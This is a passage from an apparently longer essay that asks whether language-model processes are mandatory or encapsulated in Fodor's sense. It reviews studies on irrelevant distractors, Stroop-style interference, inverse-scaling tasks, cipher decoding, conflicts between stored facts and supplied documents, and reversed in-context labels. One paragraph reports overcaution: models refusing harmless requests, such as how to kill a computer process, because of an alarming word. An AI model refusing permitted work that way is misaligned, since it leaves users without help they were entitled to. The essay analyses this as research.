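Some later models still have this problem. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that two irrelevant details reduced accuracy by about 20% in both models it tested on problems in Bangla. *DAGGER* (2026), also on Bangla problems, found that irrelevant details reduced one small model's accuracy from 53.7% to 13.0% when it worked step by step. Models trained to reason did better, but irrelevant details still lowered their accuracy by 14 to 20 percentage points, and these models produced about five times as much text as ordinary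 ones.

Reasoning can even give a distractor more influence. In tests with images, *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that reasoning models generally mentioned distractors more often than the models they were built from, especially in wrong answers. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that a small reasoning model working on arithmetic problems paid much more attention to the distracting words when it got the answer wrong. This is only a correlation, so the attention may have caused the errors, or the model may have attended to the distractor because it had already begun to use it.

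These results are the weakest evidence for mandatory operation. In most school problems every number matters, so a model that uses an irrelevant number may have misjudged what the problem requires. Fodor assigned judgments of relevance to central thinking, not to modules. A distractor that appears in a model's written reasoning has entered the kind of processing that is most open to context, and nothing suggests the model could not have left it out.

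### Whether the models simply failed to follow instructions

A model that fails to ignore something may have misunderstood the instruction or been bad at following it. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that models may have trouble with the idea of a middle letter in the flanker task. Correct answers on easy trials do not rule this out, because, as Hou and colleagues point out, a model can pass the Stroop trials in which word and colour match just by reading the word. The fake exchange in Wang and Sun's experiment succeeded where a plain request had failed, which also fits a failure to understand or follow the request.

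But weak instruction-following cannot explain everything. Dolan reports that the models in Patel's study named colours almost perfectly when the lists consisted of rows of X's. They could therefore follow the instruction through a long list when there were no words to read. Wang and Sun asked models to locate the relevant entries before answering. The models correctly placed the entries at the end of the list, but their answers did not improve.

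The clearest evidence comes from cases where a model follows the instruction and is affected anyway. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave familiar words new meanings. One prompt stated that a glossary defined "doctor" as "forest", then asked for a word related to "doctor" using only this glossary. The new meaning favours "forest" and the usual meaning favours "hospital". As a control, Wang gave the same definition to a word with no strong associations, such as "class":

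interference = log(*P*(forest) ÷ *P*(hospital)) with the neutral word − the same quantity with "doctor"

In one small model, "forest" was about 17 million times as probable as "hospital" with neutral words and about 3,000 times as probable with "doctor". The model followed the glossary in both cases, but the usual meaning of "doctor" still greatly affected the probabilities. Interference was positive on average in all 11 models, and the familiar meaning typically reduced the odds in favour of the new one by a factor of about 4 to 15, depending on the model.

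The amount of interference varied with the wording of the prompt, and it was smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. Better instruction-following may therefore weaken the effect without eliminating it, at least in models with up to nine billion parameters. The newest closed models in all these experiments, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, date from 2025, so current models might not show some of the effects at all.

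Wang's measure captures only the final probabilities, so it cannot show whether the instruction weakened the familiar association or left it intact and outweighed it later. Combining Wang's method with that of Niu and colleagues could show which happened. Researchers would put a random word in the prompt, tell the model that the word was there by mistake, and record the output of the entrainment heads. If the heads promoted the word as strongly as they did without the instruction, but its final probability fell, later processing would have overridden them. If their output shrank, the instruction would have affected the process itself, which would then not be mandatory in the full sense.

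### Why a mandatory process can still be open

A mandatory process need not be encapsulated, as the example of getting a joke showed. The reverse is also possible. A spell checker that uses only its own word list is encapsulated, but it might run only when someone asks for it.

Most of the effects in these experiments look mandatory because an outdated entry, a random word or an irrelevant sentence affects the answer. That influence also counts against encapsulation, because it means information from elsewhere in the context reaches the process that produces the answer. If a model's arithmetic were encapsulated, a remark about the shopkeeper's age could not change the price it calculates for the apples.

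One process could still be closed while another is open to its results. For example, a copying process might promote every word in the context, even if the model has computed which words are relevant. The copying process would be closed to that information about relevance, but the process that answers the question would be open to the copied words. Entrainment doesn't fit this description very well, because its strength depends on the meaning of the context and the heads involved vary with the type of question. But as with the grammar heads, this sensitivity could come from earlier layers that supply the heads with different input.

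Wang found direct evidence that interference can begin well before the final answer. In five small models, the prompt redefined a word as its opposite, such as "small" as "big". Wang then replaced some of the vectors in this prompt with those from the neutral prompt. Replacing the vectors at both mentions of "small" restored 59–89% of the lost preference for the new meaning, depending on the model. Also replacing the vector at "big" raised this to 92–106%. "Big" is the same word in both prompts, so its vectors could differ only because of the words before it. The familiar word had therefore affected how the model processed its neighbour, which is a form of penetration.

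According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, the models read words almost perfectly whether or not the ink matched, even though the words badly disrupted colour naming. This asymmetry could indicate that reading is closed to information about colour. But Caplan's objection applies, because the colour of a word's ink hardly ever helps anyone to read it.

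To make the colour helpful, researchers could hide the last letter of a word that might be "green" or "greed", print the word in green, and tell the model that every word names the colour of its ink. They would also ask the model to identify the colour and the word that the rule implies. If it answered both correctly but still read "greed" as often as it did with black ink and no rule, its reading would be unaffected by information that the model had and could use.

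## Learned responses that persist against the context, and contexts that overturn them

Training teaches a language model many responses, such as the usual ending of a proverb or the capital of a country, but a prompt can call for a different one. The process behind the trained response looks encapsulated if the response persists and open if the prompt overturns it. Experiments have found many cases of both, mostly by scoring answers, but very different processes can produce the same answer.

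### Sayings with the wrong ending

Language models usually improve as they get larger, but *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning task, Memo Trap, the prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and then begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to prefer "heavy" to the usual ending, "fonder". In most model families, accuracy on the 936 items fell steadily with size. GPT-4 scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and below every version of GPT-3.

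Three other winning tasks had a similar form:

- In Redefine, a prompt might set π to 462 and ask for its first digit. The largest model in every family did worse than the smallest.
- In Resisting Correction, the model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models corrected the spelling more often, and the trend was stronger in two families trained to follow instructions or human preferences.
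- In Pattern Match Suppression, the model had to continue "A, B, A, B, A," with an unexpected letter. Nearly all the larger models scored zero. The exceptions were GPT-4 and versions of GPT-3 with extra training.

Larger models are not necessarily more closed to instructions. A small model may avoid "fonder" only because it barely knows the saying. The prompt also contains "heavy", and contextual entrainment would make that word more likely even if the model ignored the instruction. McKenzie and colleagues point out another flaw: a model might choose "fonder" as the start of a longer ending that finishes with "heavy".

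The decline with size was also less general than it first seemed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance recovered in large enough models on six of the eleven winning tasks. None of the tasks showed a steady decline when the prompt included one worked example. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models probably find items this short easy.

### Errors that follow how common an answer is

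Trained responses can also interfere with mechanical tasks that a short computer program would get entirely right. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of sentences correctly when the answer was likely English and 13% when it was unlikely, although the rule was the same. When it had to reverse a list of words, again by the same rule, it was correct 97% of the time for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

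McCoy and colleagues then took ordinary sentences, changed one word in each, and encoded them. GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", and across the set it gave the more likely word more often than the correct one. Its accuracy also depends on how common the task is. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which people mention far less often online. People mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions.

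McCoy and colleagues explain the errors with Bayes' rule:

probability of an answer, given the input ∝ probability of the input, given the answer × probability of the answer

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded letters, and the second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of English. If a model applies the cipher unreliably, the first factor is nearly the same for "owl" and "own", so the second determines which word the model gives.

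These errors are evidence against an encapsulated decoder, even though they look like a rigid habit. Such a decoder would use only the coded letters and the cipher's rule, so it would decode "owl" as easily as "own". Either GPT-4's decoding drew on its general knowledge of English, or later processing used that knowledge to change the result. The instructions also seem to have affected some answers. With a rarer cipher, GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption" and "political climate" as "programming language", presumably because the prompt had mentioned ciphers.

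### Stored facts and supplied documents

A document in the prompt may contradict a fact that the model learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) analyses cases in which both versions are made explicit, for example because the model has committed to an answer before it reads the document. In these cases, each unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity reduced the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. If a model followed the document 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1, a 35% reduction would lower the odds to 2.6 to 1, and the model would follow the document about 72% of the time.

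*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* also cites earlier findings that when two supplied passages disagree, models prefer the one that matches what they learned in training. A person would often do the same. Someone who reads that Paris is in Belgium should doubt the document, because believing it would mean giving up many other beliefs. Fodor considered this conservatism typical of central thinking, which he believed was not encapsulated. A model that sticks to a well-established fact may therefore have taken the document into account and rejected it.

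Mistaken refusals raise the same difficulty. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests sometimes refuse harmless ones that contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. One possible cause is a mechanism that responds to "kill" and cannot use the rest of the sentence. Another is a mechanism that uses the whole sentence but has a low threshold for refusal, because training penalised dangerous answers much more than unhelpful ones. If adding a few harmless details makes the model answer, something in the model uses the context. But the mechanism that responds to "kill" might still be encapsulated, and a later one might overrule it.

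### Labels that mean the opposite

Context can also override a learned response. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with reversed labels, such as positive film reviews marked "negative", and then a new item to classify. They used six tasks with two possible answers each, and gave 16 examples per label. They scored the responses against the true labels, so a model that ignored the examples would keep its usual accuracy, and one that followed them perfectly would score far below 50%.

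The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, so it followed the reversed labels more than three-quarters of the time. Small models hardly changed, and no version of GPT-3 fell clearly below 50%. Among Google's PaLM models, the largest drop was to 31%, but the versions trained to follow instructions did not fall below chance. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found that the effect also grows with model size in other families.

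Training can strengthen this ability as well as weaken it. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes taking models already trained to follow instructions and training them further on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols. The models became much better at following reversed labels, although the extra training had included none.

Later results disagree about smaller models. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight examples to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model. On one set of film reviews, it was right 92.5% of the time after correctly labelled examples and 47.4% after examples with reversed labels. The reversed labels greatly reduced its accuracy but didn't make it reliably give the opposite answer. Krishna Kumar also reports a "semantic override" rate of exactly zero, but no other result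 was possible, because an answer counts only if it matches both the true label and the reversed one. By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all its models learned reversed labels on one group of tasks. Two of those models had little more than a billion parameters and were not standard transformers. The studies used different tasks and prompts, so size alone probably doesn't determine the outcome.

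#### Adding more examples

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) tested models with as many examples as would fit in the context. When the labels opposed what the models had learned in training, more examples improved performance, but the improvement stopped before the models had fully adopted the new rule. Extra instructions helped, but the models still did not fully adopt it.

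The models could still learn a new task from examples. Kossen and colleagues also asked them to identify which of two researchers on the team had written each of a set of private messages between the two, which could not have been in the training data. The models did clearly better than chance.

Newer work still finds both outcomes. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that models that learn only from the prompt struggle severely when they must answer "no" where "yes" would be right. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports, as its title states, that examples in the prompt can help models that process images overcome what they learned in training. It used up to 32 examples and models with up to 235 billion parameters.

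The change can be abrupt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a sharp shift in behaviour as examples accumulate, and explains it with a version of Bayes' rule:

log odds of the new rule = log odds before any examples + evidence from the examples

In this account, the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. Behaviour can still shift sharply, because moving the log odds from −3 to +3 raises the probability from about 5% to about 95%. A sudden change in a model's answers can therefore come from a gradual change inside it, and doesn't show that an encapsulated process has suddenly begun to use information from the context.

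### Words rearranged on a map

Some researchers have tested whether context changes a model's representations as well as its answers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a four-by-four grid that the model was not shown. They generated a long list of words by moving repeatedly from one square to a neighbouring one, and gave the list to Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to predict a word that could come next, meaning any neighbour of the last word on the grid.

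To see whether the model's vectors reflected the grid, they averaged each word's vectors over its recent appearances and calculated a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

energy = the sum, over all neighbouring pairs *i* and *j*, of ‖*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*‖²

Here *hᵢ* is the average vector for word *i*. The energy is low when neighbouring words on the grid have similar vectors. As the list grew longer, the energy fell, and the model's predictions improved rapidly soon after the energy reached its minimum. The words formed a rough grid when their vectors were plotted along the two directions in which they varied most.

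Some layers kept the trained meanings. In a version with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as one would expect of two fruits. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as in the ring. When Park and colleagues used the days of the week in a shuffled order, the usual weekly cycle still accounted for the two main directions of variation, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. Given enough context, the model's predictions nevertheless followed the new order.

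#### Whether the model can use the map

The model may not need the grid to predict the next word. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that the model only has to remember which words have followed the current one before, since every earlier successor is a neighbour. Induction heads do this, and silencing the heads involved considerably reduced the model's accuracy. The grid could then be a side effect of how some heads copy information about the previous word into the current position. In these lists the previous word is always a neighbour, so averaging a word's vectors over many appearances would mix in information from all its neighbours and make the vectors of neighbouring words similar.

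*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open-weight models, with between 4 and 27 billion parameters, could use the map for anything else. The models reliably predicted valid neighbours when the list was part of their own reply and they only had to continue it. They struggled when the same list was in the user's message and they had to start a new reply, although the map in their vectors was just as good.

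In a second task, the prompt gave the list and then pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as "give the word two squares down". The models had to apply the rule to a new word. They reached about 40% accuracy on the four-by-four grid and generally did worse on larger ones. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so they could learn the rule. The words' vectors also reflected the map less faithfully in the example pairs than in the list.

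Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if researchers can detect it but the model doesn't use it in the task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing before they answer, did better on words arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt described the grid explicitly, the two Gemini models answered almost perfectly.

A change in a word's vectors shows that information from the context reached that position, but not that the context altered the processes that normally use the word's meaning. For example, a process for recalling that apples are fruit might work as before while another direction in the same vector reflects the apple's place on a grid.

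### What an answer leaves open

Neither a persistent answer nor a corrected one shows whether a process is encapsulated. Suppose that one component of a model supports "fonder" because it completes the saying, and another supports "heavy" because of the instruction. The model gives whichever word has more support. With invented scores, five cases might look like this:

| Case | Support for "fonder" | Support for "heavy" | Answer |
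|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 8 | 0 | fonder |
| Saying component closed, instruction weak | 8 | 6 | fonder |
| Saying component open, instruction weak | 7 | 6 | fonder |
| Saying component closed but overridden | 8 | 10 | heavy |
| Saying component penetrated | 3 | 6 | heavy |

In the third row, the instruction changes the output of the component that completes the saying, but not by enough to change the model's answer. In the fourth row, the component works exactly as it does without any instruction, but the model gives a different answer. Someone who saw only the answers would wrongly conclude that the component was closed in the third row and that the instruction had penetrated it in the fourth.

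The model's exact probabilities are more informative than its answer but have the same limitation. The relative probability of two words depends only on the difference between their total scores, so a lead of 2 for "heavy" could come from 10 against 8 or from 6 against 4. Bayes' rule doesn't help either, because it describes only how the answer depends on the evidence and prior expectations. A single open process could weigh the two together, or two closed processes could each supply one for a later step to combine.

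For the same reason, the effect of a fact's popularity doesn't show whether the memory process is closed or open. A closed process might produce a stronger signal for well-known facts, or an open one might give documents less weight when they contradict such facts.

A model's answers can still rule some possibilities out. If any instruction changes a model's answer, the model as a whole is open to that instruction. When the examples reversed the labels, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell to 22.5%. If the examples had disrupted its ability to recognise a positive review, its accuracy would have moved towards 50% instead. The process that tells the two classes apart must therefore have survived largely intact, while the link between each class and the word used to name it changed.

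Krishna Kumar's result is more ambiguous, because accuracy near 50% could have at least two causes. The model might have stopped distinguishing good reviews from bad ones, or it might have recognised them correctly but followed neither of two ways of labelling them consistently.

### Tracing the competition inside the model

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) provides a possible mechanism for the labels. It studied three transformers with three to four billion parameters as they learned arbitrary labels from examples, and found the same steps in each:

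1. The stream at each label in the examples records which label it is.
2. Heads in the middle layers add the class of the example that came just before it.
3. When the model reaches the new item, heads in the upper layers look for labels stored with the same class and copy them to the output.

In this circuit, the examples determine which label goes with a class, but the model must still classify the new item. With reversed labels, the model would still classify a positive review as positive, and the upper heads would then retrieve the label "negative". This fits the inference from text-davinci-002's accuracy.

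The ordinary meaning of "negative" would still favour the usual label. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* also describes "brakes" that act on word meaning. In one family of models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the brakes were stronger in models that followed reversed labels more. If the brakes cancel the usual association after another component has produced it, they override that component. If they change the input from which the component produces the association, they may penetrate it. The correlation between brake strength and following reversed labels is consistent with either possibility.

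#### Heads for memory and heads for context

Researchers have looked for attention heads that favour the facts a model remembers and heads that favour what a document in its context states. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports that Jin and colleagues identified heads that select information when the two conflict, and removed some of them to control whether a model relied on memory or context. This suggests that memory and context affect the answer through partly separate routes. If the memory heads produced the same output whatever the document stated, and the context heads merely outweighed them, the document would override the remembered fact without affecting how the model recalled it.

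But *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes the division of labour between memory heads and context heads in terms of each head's dominant function, not its only one. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) summarises work by Li and colleagues in which the two kinds of head could switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. A head that switches roles is not a fixed store of facts that ignores the document. As with the grammar heads, however, the head's own rule may stay the same while earlier layers give it different input.

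Li and colleagues also found that the effects of several interventions aren't necessarily additive. If two closed processes each wrote an answer into the stream and a later step added them, we would expect their effects on the scores to be roughly additive. Non-additive effects therefore suggest that the processes affect each other, although normalisation and self-repair could also produce them.

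*To Copy or Not to Copy* reports that making a model copy from its context is easier than making it recall a stored fact. This is slight evidence against pure overriding, because if memory always supplied its answer at full strength, weakening the context's contribution should bring that answer back. But the intervention used to induce recall may have been less effective.

Blocking attention can help to show where a document has its effect. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) stops the tokens that name the subject of a question from attending to the supplied document in all layers up to a cut-off. Suppose a question asks who founded a company, and the model recalls the founder at the company's name. If blocking this route makes the model give the remembered answer more often, the document must normally affect processing at the name, which would be evidence that it changes recall itself,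 or at least the input to recall. If the model still follows the document, the information must reach the answer by another route and could override a memory that the model has retrieved as usual.

Park and colleagues' weekday experiment looks more like overriding, since the vectors kept the usual cycle while the model's predictions followed the new order. Wang's experiment with redefined words points towards penetration, because the usual meaning of one word affected how the model processed the next. Models therefore seem to do both. For reversed labels, the evidence favours the view that the process for recognising the class stays intact and the model then chooses a different label. For stored facts, it favours a competition between heads, in which the context also changes what some of them do.

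### Answers corrected by written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing can often avoid a trained response. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* found that adding intermediate steps to the worked example greatly improved performance, and on many tasks performance then rose with model size across the whole range of sizes. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning ...*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than older models on uncommon tasks. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the second letter of each word 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4.

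But o1 was still affected by how likely an answer was. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write more reasoning before unlikely answers. When forming acronyms, it was almost equally accurate with first and second letters but used far more tokens for second letters. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at the reverse.

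This resembles a person who still sees the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal and has to measure them to get the right answer. o1 might need the extra tokens to override a preference for likely text that its reasoning leaves unchanged, or it might need them only because unlikely sentences are harder to decode. OpenAI did not show users o1's reasoning, so McCoy and colleagues could count its tokens but not check whether o1 had first written the likelier answer and then corrected it. They suggest that the preference for likely text could affect how o1 writes its reasoning, how it chooses between lines of reasoning, or both.

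Written reasoning can override the model's first reading of a problem, but the causal mask prevents it from changing that reading. The written steps are part of the context at later positions, so a note such as "the last word has to be 'heavy'" might weaken the component that completes the saying, or leave it unchanged and strengthen a competing one. To find out which, researchers would have to measure that component's output just before the final word, with and without the note.

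Reasoning does not always help a model use its context. When Lepori and colleagues removed the written reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro, it did worse on both of their tasks. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did substantially better without the reasoning.
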